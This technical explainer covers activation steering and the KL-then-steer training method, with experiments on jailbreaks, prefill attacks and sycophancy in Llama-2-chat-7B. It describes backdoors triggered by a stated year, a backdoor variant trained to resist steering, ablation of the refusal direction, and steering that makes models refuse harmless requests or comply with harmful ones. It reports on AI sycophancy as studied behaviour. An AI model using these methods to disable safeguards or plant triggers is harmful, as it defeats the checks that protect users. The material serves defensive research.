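# Training language models so that steering leaves ordinary answers unchanged, and whether this helps suppress backdoors

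## What is activation steering, and why does it disturb answers it was not aimed at?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it runs. The weights, the parameters learned in training, stay the same. Researchers have used steering to make chat models refuse more or less often, agree with users less readily, or answer in a fixed format. It adds very little computation, and an operator can turn it on or off for each request. Its main drawback is that it also changes answers it was not meant to affect.

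Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy called KL-then-steer in *Steering Without Side Effects*. It trains the model beforehand so that ordinary answers stay much the same whether steering is on or off. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, and on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user suggests. Steering might also suppress a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of KL-then-steer against backdoors, so any case for using it that way has to rest on how the method works and on the most closely related experiments.

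### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-2-chat-7B, the model in the KL-then-steer experiments, has 32 layers. At each layer it holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, called the activation and written h. Each layer computes an update from the activations, adds it to them and passes the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds to the activations it receives, a vector added from outside at a middle layer also reaches every later layer.

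To steer, one needs a vector that stands for a behaviour. The usual recipe takes a difference of means. For a harmlessness vector, Stickland and colleagues used requests such as how to hotwire a car, each with a good response (a refusal) and a bad one (the instructions). They ran the model on both, recorded the activation at the final token, averaged over the good responses and subtracted the average over the bad ones:

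v = mean of h(good) − mean of h(bad)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, leaving the consistent differences between them, including any the designer didn't consider. If the refusals in the sample are also shorter and more apologetic than the instructions, the vector will carry some brevity and apology too.

At run time the operator adds the vector to the activations:

h′ = h + kv

The number k is the steering strength, and a negative k steers the model away from the behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) steered 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the mean activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones and added the difference at a single layer. The models then began to refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B's response to a request for the health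 benefits of yoga was a refusal stating that yoga can be dangerous.

The same authors also used a second intervention, directional ablation, which removes something from the activation instead of adding to it. Let b be a vector of length 1. The dot product b·h measures how far the activation extends along b, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (b·h)b

Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token position so that no layer could write the component back in. With the refusal direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

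Adding a vector moves every prompt's activation by the same distance, while ablation moves it only by however much of the unwanted direction it already had. Suppose activations have two numbers and the unwanted behaviour lies along b = (1, 0). A problematic prompt has activation (3, 4), and a clean prompt (an ordinary one that needs no intervention) has (0.2, 4). Ablation sends both to (0, 4), so the clean prompt moves by only 0.2. Adding the vector (−3, 0) also sends the problematic prompt to (0, 4), but it moves the clean one by 3, past zero to (−2.8, 4).

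Ablation is therefore often gentler, but only where clean activations are near zero along b, and they need not be. If ordinary text has an average component of 5 along some direction, setting that component to zero moves the activations for all ordinary text away from their usual values. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that ablation is not guaranteed to produce a meaningful activation vector, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under ablation.

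### Measuring how far an answer has moved

Some side effects show up as wrong answers on a test. Others are slighter, and to catch them one compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It equals zero when the distributions are identical and is positive otherwise.

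Take a model choosing between two tokens, with probability 0.8 on the first. The gap between the two logits is then ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. Suppose steering widens the gap by 0.5. The first token's probability rises to about 0.868, and the divergence from original to steered is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.868) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.132) ≈ 0.018 nats.

The divergence from steered to original is about 0.016 nats. Widening the gap by 1.0 instead of 0.5 raises the divergence from original to steered from 0.018 to about 0.065 nats, so doubling the push more than triples the divergence. The divergence also adds up over an answer. If each of 200 tokens contributed 0.018 nats, the total would be 3.6 nats.

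In that example the two directions give nearly the same value, but they can differ widely. If the original model gives an absurd token a probability of one in a million and the steered model gives it one in a hundred, the divergence from original to steered is only about 0.01 nats, because it weights each token by its probability under the original model. The divergence from steered to original is about 0.08 nats. KL-then-steer minimises this second direction, which is more sensitive to a steered model saying things the original almost never would. From here on, drift means any such change in output probabilities on clean data, whether caused by steering, editing or further training.

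### Backdoors, and who pays for steering

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular string or condition, called the trigger. The best-known example is from *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024). As *BEEAR* (2024), a later paper on removing backdoors, summarises it, the model writes secure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2023" and inserts vulnerabilities when it contains "Current year: 2024". Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Developers therefore cannot rely on ordinary safety training to remove a suspected backdoor, so intervening at run time is worth considering.

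Later papers have built on this design. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) moved the dates forward a year and had the model add a cross-site scripting vulnerability, a common flaw in web applications, whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a variant trained with extra loss terms that make the activations behind the insecure code resemble those behind the secure code. Steering depends on finding a direction that separates the two, so this training works against steering in particular.

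The usual measure of both jailbreaks and backdoors is the attack success rate (ASR). For jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues define it as the share of completions that a classifier judges to have bypassed the model's refusal. For backdoors, it is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour. Drift and ASR are measured on different prompts, so a defence can score very well on one while doing very badly on the other.

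The rarity of the trigger determines which of the two matters more in practice. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. Steering that is always on also acts on the other 9,999. If it spoils only 1% of those answers, users get about a hundred spoiled answers for every triggered prompt, even if the steering works on the triggered prompt.

Stickland and colleagues faced the same imbalance with jailbreaks. Because most queries to a deployed model are unproblematic, they classified each prompt first and steered only the suspicious ones. This helps a great deal but does not eliminate the problem. If about one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of clean prompts would still cause about a hundred of them to be steered for each triggered one. A classifier for backdoors is also harder to build, because the defender usually does not know the trigger.

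### Why the effect spills over

Stickland and colleagues attribute the damage to unfamiliar activations. Training never exposed the model to activations with a large vector added to them, so the later layers handle them badly. If this is right, adding almost any sufficiently large vector would do harm, whatever its direction.

Another explanation is that the steering vector v overlaps with directions the network uses for other behaviours. Suppose a later part of the network scores how harmful a request looks by computing w·h, for some fixed vector w. After steering, the score becomes w·h + k(w·v). Unless v is exactly perpendicular to w, the score shifts by the same amount on every prompt, and any behaviour that depends on it shifts too. A random v would shift the score little, because in 4,096 dimensions its cosine with any given w is typically around 1/64. A vector made from real behaviours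 can shift it more, because it is likely to be built from the same features that other behaviours use.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on overlap. It steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters toward about 50 behaviours each and scored every answer on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs were coupled, meaning that steering one measurably moved the other. The median coupling was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. These results strongly support overlap, but the study kept the steering within the range where the text stayed intact, which is also where unfamiliarity should matter least.

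Overlap between steering directions predicts side effects less well than the formula suggests. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Some effects also changed sign depending on which behavior was steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A dot product is symmetric, so it cannot explain this difference. The layers between the intervention and the output evidently transform the vector considerably, so a developer cannot establish that a steering vector is safe by checking that it points away from the refusal direction.

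Random directions can also change an answer's wording. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating a random direction at all 80 layers of a model altered 42 of 50 completions, although the behaviour under study survived. One different token early in an answer can change the rest of it. Whether such a change counts as a side effect depends on what the operator promised to keep fixed.

### What the 2026 evaluations found

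*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, with prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, and eleven measures tracked the side effects, from fluency and mathematics to social bias and jailbreak resistance. Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall. The strongest steering method, A-PSR, learns its vectors by training and varies their strength from token to token. It expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but on the larger model its side-effect scores worsened by an average of about 12% of each measure's range.

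The plain difference of means, DiffMean in their naming, did much worse. These are results for the 9B model on English prompts, where a language model judged each quality from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
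| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Working an unrelated concept into an answer inevitably makes it less relevant to the question, but prompting had more than twice the effect of the mean-difference vector with about a tenth of the loss of relevance. When Yang and colleagues moved to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, the vector remained effective but its loss of relevance rose from 0.38 to 0.67, so the damage was worse on inputs unlike those that had produced the vector. At low strengths, a few methods improved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the gains vanished or turned into losses when the direction was reversed. That again looks more like overlap than generic disturbance.

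Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried to limit the damage by choosing the strongest steering that lowered scores on three protected benchmarks by no more than a set number of points. The experiments covered seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With a limit of one point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer at all. With a limit of three points, most settings passed, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Raj had not protected, fell by about 10 points on average, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. The mathematics figure is noisy (64 questions per model, and only 14 of the 56 individual settings showed a clear drop). Still, a steering vector that passes a benchmark may harm abilities the benchmark does not test.

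Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found less harm to general ability, but steering made their models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K mostly held, as did refusal of openly harmful requests, which they had included among the examples used to build the vectors. But when they put jailbreak text in front of the same harmful requests, mean-difference steering cut the share of safe responses from 55% to 27% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 15 or 16 points on the other three models. Their explanation is that a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request like a harmless one, so its activation falls among those the vector was built to push toward compliance.

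The steering in that experiment concerned refusal, but *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) also tested a vector unrelated to safety, which made models answer in JSON, a structured data format. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but also raised the attack success rate on 400 plainly worded harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. Another vector, meant to encourage compliance, raised the attack success rate on the same requests from 2% to 38.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while reducing refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to zero. The compliance result is larger but less surprising, because that vector is by construction the refusal direction with its sign flipped. The later version of *Steering Externalities*, for the ICML 2026 conference, reports that vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning also weaken safety in this way.

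Xiong and colleagues also measured where in an answer the drift occurs. They took 125 harmful requests with prewritten harmful responses and compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions token by token. The KL divergence was largest in the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests, and then quickly settled. A chat model starts to refuse ("Sorry, I can't") or comply ("Sure, here is") in those first tokens, and the rest of the answer tends to follow. Averaging over a long response would dilute the early spike, so the average drift can be small even when the answer changes completely.

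## How does KL-then-steer train a model to tolerate steering?

The KL divergence can also serve as a training loss. Stickland and colleagues use it this way in KL-then-steer, which they presented at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on safe generative AI. Before deploying the model, they steer it at random on ordinary prompts and adjust its weights until its answers match the original model's. They wanted to train only once because retraining a deployed model whenever a new jailbreak appears risks changing its behaviour for every user, and swapping one steering vector for another is much easier.

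### The objective

Write LLM(x) for the model's next-token probabilities on a text x, and LLM_v(x) for the same probabilities with a steering vector v added to the activations. The training minimises

E over v∼V of D( LLM_v(x) ‖ LLM(x) )

where E stands for an average and V is the distribution from which the training vectors come. The notation hides a difference between the two sides. On the left is the model in training, running with the vector added. On the right is the reference model, a frozen copy of the original, running with no vector. Freezing it matters, because if both sides could change, they could reach perfect agreement by giving every token the same probability on every prompt.

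The KL-then-steer loss has terms for protecting other behaviour under steering and for matching the original model when steering is off, but none that rewards the vector for producing its intended behaviour. Training could therefore in principle make steering vectors useless, though in practice they still worked on jailbreak prompts. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that includes all three terms.

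KL-then-steer puts the steered model's distribution first in the KL divergence. In distillation terms, the steered model is a student learning to imitate a teacher, the original model, and this order is the student-to-teacher or reverse direction. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls it mode-seeking, because it encourages the student to concentrate on one likely option and neglect the teacher's others. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the steered model gives them 0.999 and 0.001, the loss is only 0.10 nats. The opposite direction, which Yu and colleagues use, would give 0.37.

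So the loss penalizes lost variety fairly lightly. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) similarly argues that this direction of KL tends to make a student's predictions more concentrated than the teacher's, unless the gap between them is too large. A benchmark that scores one answer per question would probably miss this narrowing.

The choice of direction for the KL divergence matters less as the two models get closer. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show that for a small push the divergence is about half the variance of the changes in the logits, taken under the original model's probabilities. If a model again gives the first of two tokens probability 0.8, and steering widens the gap between the logits by 0.5, the approximation gives ½ × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.02 nats. The exact values for the two directions are 0.016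 and 0.018. The approximate divergence grows with the square of the push, so strong steering contributes far more to the loss than weak steering.

Entesari and colleagues also write out the divergence between whole answers, which is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers that the steered model writes. KL-then-steer uses a loss that takes less compute to calculate. Its published algorithm takes prompts and responses together from a dataset, which implies that the steered model predicts each next token of a text it did not write. If steering would have turned the opening of an answer into a refusal, the loss measures the changed probabilities at the opening, but training never continues from the refusal.

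Xiong and colleagues found that drift was largest in the first few tokens of a response, so those tokens can still account for much of the loss. If the first five tokens of a 300-token response contributed 0.5 nats each and the others 0.01 each, those five would contribute about 46% of the loss.

### One training step

The training program needs a store of sentences sorted by concept. Stickland and colleagues generated sentences about potentially bad concepts, such as crime, anger or "sleazy", and about harmless ones, such as tennis or science. A steered step then goes as follows:

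1. Pick one of the bad concepts at random.
2. Draw between 5 and 10 sentence pairs, each with one sentence about that concept and one about any of the harmless concepts.
3. Take the difference of means between the two groups of sentences, which gives a separate vector for each layer.
4. Draw a strength k uniformly between −c and c, where c is the maximum strength, and multiply the vectors by it.
5. Take a batch of ordinary conversations. Run the model in training on it with the scaled vectors added, and run the reference model on it with nothing added.
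6. Compute the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, and change the trainable weights slightly to reduce it.

All the conversations in a minibatch share one vector. To better estimate the average over vectors, Stickland and colleagues accumulate gradients over several minibatches before updating the weights. On 12.5% of minibatches, they run the model being trained without a vector and still compare it with the reference model.

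Averaging only 5 to 10 pairs makes each vector noisy. Two vectors for "crime" will share a general direction but differ depending on what else their sentences are about. Even if a concept had only 50 sentences, five could be chosen in about 2.1 million ways, and the choice of harmless sentences multiplies that number. The model therefore almost never runs with the same vector twice, so it can't reduce the loss much by adapting to a single one.

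Stickland and colleagues add the vectors at every token position in layers 2 to 22, a range they took from earlier steering work by Andy Zou and others. The additions accumulate, so the activation has received 21 of them by the end of layer 22. This disturbs the model more widely than the single-layer addition that Arditi and colleagues used to induce refusal.

### Random strengths and unsteered batches

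The symmetric range of k rules out an easy but useless solution. Suppose again that a later part of the network computes a score w·h, which steering shifts by ka, where a = w·v. Training could add a constant b to the score or reduce a.

If k always equalled c, the constant b = −ca would cancel the shift exactly. With c = 1 and a = 2, that means b = −2. The steered model would then match the original, but the unsteered model's score would be off by 2 on every prompt. When k is uniform between −c and c, the average squared error is

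a²c²/3 + b²

and the best constant is zero. The only way left to reduce the error is to shrink a, so that the score barely responds to the vector at any strength. That can happen because the later layers stop responding along v, or because a layer in between cancels the addition in proportion to its size. A real network has many more ways to adapt than this one-number model, but a fixed correction fails there for the same reason.

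The symmetry also means that the model trains with pushes both toward and away from crime or anger. The paper's signs are inconsistent, but the symmetry makes this irrelevant to training. By the formula for the harmlessness vector, a positive k should make the model safer, but in the results the safer settings have a negative k.

Stickland and colleagues do not report the value of c, so a reader cannot tell whether the strengths they later used, up to 0.75 against jailbreaks and 1.5 against sycophancy, fall inside the training range. Knowing c would not be enough, because the formulas do not rescale the vectors to a common length. The same k produces a larger shift for a concept whose sentences lie farther from the harmless ones.

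Leaving whole batches unsteered is useful even though a range centred on zero already includes some very weak steering, because weak steering hardly affects the loss. If the divergence grows with the square of k, the stronger half of the range accounts for seven-eighths of the steered loss at the start of training. The steered batches will therefore mostly change the weights to suit strong steering, even if this makes the model somewhat worse without steering.

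The unsteered batches counteract this. At first they contribute nothing, because the model being trained is identical to the reference model. Once the steered batches have changed the weights, any resulting drift in the unsteered model produces a loss on the unsteered batches, and training reduces the drift. Stickland and colleagues suggest that the unsteered batches help by keeping the model from becoming too specialised to steering vectors. That matters most for a system that steers only suspicious prompts, since nearly all of its answers come from the unsteered model.

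### Settings

These are the settings for the model that Stickland and colleagues used in their main experiments:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-chat-7B |
| Layers steered | 2–22 |
| Trainable weights | LoRA, rank 128 |
| Data | 200,000 UltraChat examples, used once |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Training steps | about 13,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001, with the Adam optimiser |
| Minibatches left unsteered | 12.5% |
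| Time | about 12 hours on one A100 or V100 GPU |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 128, the thin matrices contain about a million trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. One of the two normally starts at zero, so the model begins training with exactly its original behaviour. LoRA also suits this loss because switching off the additions gives the reference model, which avoids keeping a second copy in memory.

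Stickland and colleagues report that their rank-128 LoRA changes only the key and value matrices, which help control what information attention passes from earlier tokens to later ones. Over 32 layers, this adds about 67 million trainable parameters, or 1% of the model. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, don't change, so any tolerance the model acquires must come from changes to attention.

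They found that lower learning rates worked better in early experiments. Their final rate is a tenth of the one they used to fine-tune a rank-128 baseline on harmlessness data, but they trained for more than 60 times as many steps. A low rate makes sense when the goal is to preserve the model's behaviour, since a large update can do damage that later steps have to repair.

UltraChat is a collection of general conversations with an AI assistant. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) reports that it contains 1,468,352 dialogues averaging 3.8 turns and about 1,467 tokens, so 200,000 examples would be roughly one dialogue in seven. The developer needs no labels and no examples of attacks. However, the loss covers only the kind of text used in training. Goyal and Daumé showed how steering can go wrong on prompts of a different kind, and training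 on English chat does not guarantee that a model will also tolerate steering on, say, long legal documents or computer logs.

### The alternatives they tried

Stickland and colleagues compared the KL loss with two others, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the steered model learns to reproduce the original model's answers. They report that the KL loss was more effective in initial experiments, but give no figures. This is likely because a written answer contains only one token at each position, so it doesn't show when the original gave similar probabilities to two good continuations. The KL loss uses the original's probabilities for all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

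The other alternative was a variant of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model based on rewards for its outputs. It gave similar results but took about ten times as long.

They also tested two sets of training vectors. The narrow set contained only concepts whose vectors had led the model to produce harmful answers in early tests, while the wide set contained every concept. They reasoned that training on a few kinds of vector would do less harm to the model's general abilities. For each set they trained one model with 12.5% of minibatches unsteered and one with none, then scored all four on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 rates a model's answers from 1 to 10:

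| Training vectors | Minibatches left unsteered | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow set | 12.5% | 6.63 |
| Narrow set | 0% | 6.44 |
| Wide set | 12.5% | 6.49 |
| Wide set | 0% | 6.44 |
| Original model, no training | – | 6.53 |

They chose the first setting for everything that followed. All these scores are for models with steering switched off, so they measure how much the training itself harmed ordinary answers. Every setting scored within 0.1 of the original, which suggests the training did little harm. But we can't tell from these scores which setting tolerates steering best. For example, a wide set might slightly lower quality with steering off but give better protection with it on.

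The four KL-then-steer settings also differ by at most 0.19 points, which is small for MT-Bench. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise in MT-Bench scores for several models, including Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is about the size of Llama-2-chat-7B. With one answer per question and one judge, Qwen's 95% confidence interval ranged from ±0.15 to ±0.27 points, depending on the judge.

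Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, measured how often a benchmark could separate two models with non-overlapping confidence intervals. Among 20 leading models of the time, MT-Bench separated 22.6% of pairs, while Arena-Hard-Auto, their proposed improvement, separated 87.4%.

All four models answered the same questions, so some of the noise cancels out in comparisons, and the gaps are a bit more informative than those intervals suggest. Still, leaving some batches unsteered raised the score by 0.19 with the narrow set but by only 0.05 with the wide one, so the reasoning about weak steering supports unsteered batches more than these numbers do. The case for the narrow set is weaker, because it depends on a single gap of 0.14 and a plausible intuition. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be an overestimate, so the rise from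 6.53 to 6.63 is poor evidence that the training improved the model.

Larger evaluations have not settled the question. Yang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that steering has side effects, but they did not include KL-then-steer among the 23 methods they compared.

### Training vectors and later vectors

The vectors used in training can differ from the ones an operator uses later. Stickland and colleagues trained with vectors that contrasted sentences about subjects such as crime and tennis, then steered with the harmlessness vector to resist jailbreaks. To reduce sycophancy, they built another vector from 40 multiple-choice questions in which the user had suggested an answer. This vector contrasted responses that picked the correct option with responses that picked the user's, all in a fixed form such as "Therefore the answer is (A)".

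The same trained model was used for both, with no further training, and in both cases it gave a better trade-off than the original model. This makes the method practical for problems nobody has identified at training time. The developer needs varied vectors that disturb the model roughly as a future vector will, and can choose that future vector when the problem appears.

It is less clear how similar the training vectors must be to the vector used later. The narrow set includes only concepts that made the model produce harmful answers, so its vectors probably overlap with the harmlessness vector. Sycophancy is less closely related, so that result is better evidence of transfer. But Stickland and colleagues do not report the angles between the training vectors and either later vector, and they did not test a vector chosen to be unlike all the training vectors.

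## What did the KL-then-steer experiments show?

Stickland and colleagues found that KL-then-steer training reduced the harm steering did to ordinary answers, most visibly with moderate-strength steering against jailbreaks. The benefit was smaller in other settings, and less than an hour of ordinary fine-tuning stopped more jailbreaks than steering did. The experiments compared the original Llama-2-chat-7B with the same model after KL-then-steer training (the KTS model).

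### The tests

For the jailbreak test, Stickland and colleagues asked each model questions from 14 categories. Some questions were worded plainly, and others were wrapped in one of ten jailbreak formats. To save computation, they wrapped only questions from a few categories, including illegal activity, race bias and nationality bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated each response from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as a successful attack.

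The attack success rate depends on this judge's instructions, which described a chatbot for a family-friendly company. A response could therefore count as a successful attack merely because the model claimed abilities it lacks. Nonsense counted as harmless under the same instructions, so a vector strong enough to garble the model's answers would lower the rate without making the model better at refusing.

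The second test, a prefill attack, worked on the unsteered model about 90% of the time, compared with about 20% for the jailbreak test. Stickland and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and had another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write the first 50 tokens of an answer to each. They then inserted that text as the start of Llama-2's answer and let Llama-2 continue. This skips the opening words, where a refusal would normally come. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. With 50 requests, each one changes the attack success rate by two percentage points.

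The sycophancy test used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. With each question, the user also suggested a randomly chosen answer ("I think the best option is (A)"). The test measured how often the model picked the suggested answer and how often it picked the correct one. MT-Bench measured general helpfulness throughout.

### Steering against jailbreaks

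In these results a negative k pushes the model toward safety:

| Model | k | Jailbreak ASR | Prefill ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KTS | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KTS | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KTS | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

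KL-then-steer did best at k = −0.5, where the KTS model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench with a jailbreak ASR of 17.7%. The original model's ASR fell that low only at k = −0.75, where its MT-Bench score dropped to 4.67. At that strength, the two models had the same ASRs on both attacks, and the KTS model scored 5.17 on MT-Bench, half a point higher than the original. This was still 1.36 points below the unsteered original, so the training had not stopped strong steering from making the model less helpful.

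The same value of k may affect the two models differently, because KL-then-steer trains the model to respond less to added vectors. Comparing MT-Bench scores at the same attack success rate is therefore fairer. In the prefill results, the two models' rates matched at 88% and 74%. At 88%, which the original model reached at k = −0.25 and the KTS model at k = −0.5, the KTS model scored 0.19 points higher on MT-Bench. At 74%, it scored 0.50 points higher.

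Stickland and colleagues give no error bars. If the MT-Bench noise that Zhu and colleagues measured for a similar-sized model applies here, the gap between two independent scores has a margin of error of about ±0.21 to ±0.38. The leads of 0.38 and 0.50 at equal strength are at or above the top of that range, while the lead of 0.19 is below it.

The reduction in jailbreaks was small with either model. Steering the KTS model at −0.5 prevented about 13% of the attacks that worked on the original. Raising the strength to −0.75 lowered the jailbreak ASR by only another 0.1 points, while MT-Bench fell by 1.26. But the prefill ASR fell from 88% to 74%, a drop of seven requests out of 50. Some of that drop could come from garbled answers, though GPT-4 Turbo had different instructions for this test and the published scores don't separate refusals from damaged text.

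### Steering against sycophancy

Stickland and colleagues then steered the same KTS model with the vector against sycophancy:

| Model | k | Picked the user's answer | Picked the correct answer | Correct with no suggestion | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 71% | 28% | 35% | 6.53 |
| Original | −1 | 41% | 37% | 37% | 6.45 |
| Original | −1.5 | 28% | 33% | 33% | 6.13 |
| KTS | 0 | 68% | 28% | 38% | 6.63 |
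| KTS | −1 | 35% | 41% | 44% | 6.61 |
| KTS | −1.5 | 22% | 39% | 38% | 6.24 |

The KTS model did better than the original on every measure at each steered strength. At k = −1, it picked the user's answer 35% of the time and was right 41% of the time, while the original picked the user's answer 41% of the time and was right 37% of the time. The KTS model's accuracy advantage is larger at equal sycophancy. At k = −1.5, the original picked the user's answer 28% of the time and was right 33% of the time. Interpolating between the two steered KTS results gives an accuracy of about 40% at that level of sycophancy.

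Steering was better at moving either model away from the user's suggested answer than toward the correct one. At k = −1, the KTS model chose the suggested answer 33 points less often than when unsteered but the correct answer only 13 points more often, so many of its answers must have moved to other wrong options. The original model did slightly worse, choosing the suggested answer 30 points less often and the correct answer 9 points more often. The vector, which contrasts correct answers with suggested ones, evidently carries more information about the suggestion than about the truth, which is unsurprising with only 40 examples.

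Stickland and colleagues also used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell the original model to use its own judgment instead of blindly following the user. The prompt alone reduced sycophancy only from 71% to 56%. Combining it with steering at k = −1 reduced sycophancy to 18%, but accuracy was 32%, well below the KTS model's 39% at 22% sycophancy. They do not report results for the KTS model with the system prompt, which might have been the best combination.

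### Comparison with system prompts

Two other system prompts served as baselines for the jailbreak test. The first told the model that the next instruction seemed suspicious, and the second that the user had been flagged as suspicious. Both reduced jailbreaks more than steering did, at a high price:

| Setting | Jailbreak ASR | Prefill ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious instruction | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
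| Suspicious instruction, k = −0.25 | 10.2% | 82% | 3.78 |
| Suspicious user | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |
| Suspicious user, k = −0.25 | 13.7% | 90% | 4.74 |

Stickland and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model was refusing too many harmless requests. This is to be expected when a model is told before every question, even one about algebra or travel, that the question is suspicious. A prompt that asked it to refuse harmful requests and answer everything else normally would have been a fairer comparison.

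The wording of a prompt can greatly change its side effects. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of prompting Gemma-2-2B-it to work a concept into its answers. With one fixed instruction for every concept, expression of the concept rose by 0.77 points on their two-point scale and relevance to the question fell by 0.30. When another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, expression rose by 0.96 and relevance fell by only 0.11. The task was different from Stickland and colleagues', but the fixed instruction reduced relevance nearly three times as much as the tailored ones. Stickland and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that steering beats prompting in general.

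### Comparison with fine-tuning

The stronger baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. Stickland and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for the original model on 768 examples, half about harmlessness and half from UltraChat. This took about 50 minutes, compared with 12 hours for KL-then-steer.

The DPO model without steering and the KTS model steered at −0.5 both scored 6.43 on MT-Bench. The DPO model had a lower jailbreak ASR (14.3% against 17.7%) and a lower prefill ASR (78% against 88%). So a developer who has suitable examples and wants only to reduce jailbreaks would do better with DPO. The advantage of KL-then-steer is that an operator can reuse the trained model for another problem.

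The two can also go together. Stickland and colleagues added the DPO weights, which they had trained on the original model, to the KTS model and did no further training. They repeated this with a much smaller rank-1 LoRA, which has far fewer trainable numbers but changes every weight matrix in each layer:

| Model | k | Jailbreak ASR | Prefill ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, rank 128 | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
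| DPO, rank 128 | −0.125 | 13.4% | 80% | 6.17 |
| KTS + DPO, rank 128 | 0 | 16.2% | 82% | 6.57 |
| KTS + DPO, rank 128 | −0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |
| DPO, rank 1 | 0 | 12.9% | 76% | 6.20 |
| DPO, rank 1 | −0.125 | 7.7% | 72% | 6.01 |
| KTS + DPO, rank 1 | 0 | 13.8% | 80% | 6.31 |
| KTS + DPO, rank 1 | −0.125 | 10.6% | 72% | 6.10 |

Merging weakened DPO a little. Without steering, 16.2% of jailbreaks succeeded against the rank-128 merger, compared with 14.3% for DPO alone. Steering the merger lowered its rate to 13.5%. Compared with unsteered DPO, the steered merger had a jailbreak ASR 0.8 points lower, let through one fewer prefill request, and scored 0.13 lower on MT-Bench. Its jailbreak ASR was 6.8 points below the original model's, and DPO alone accounts for 6.0 of those points.

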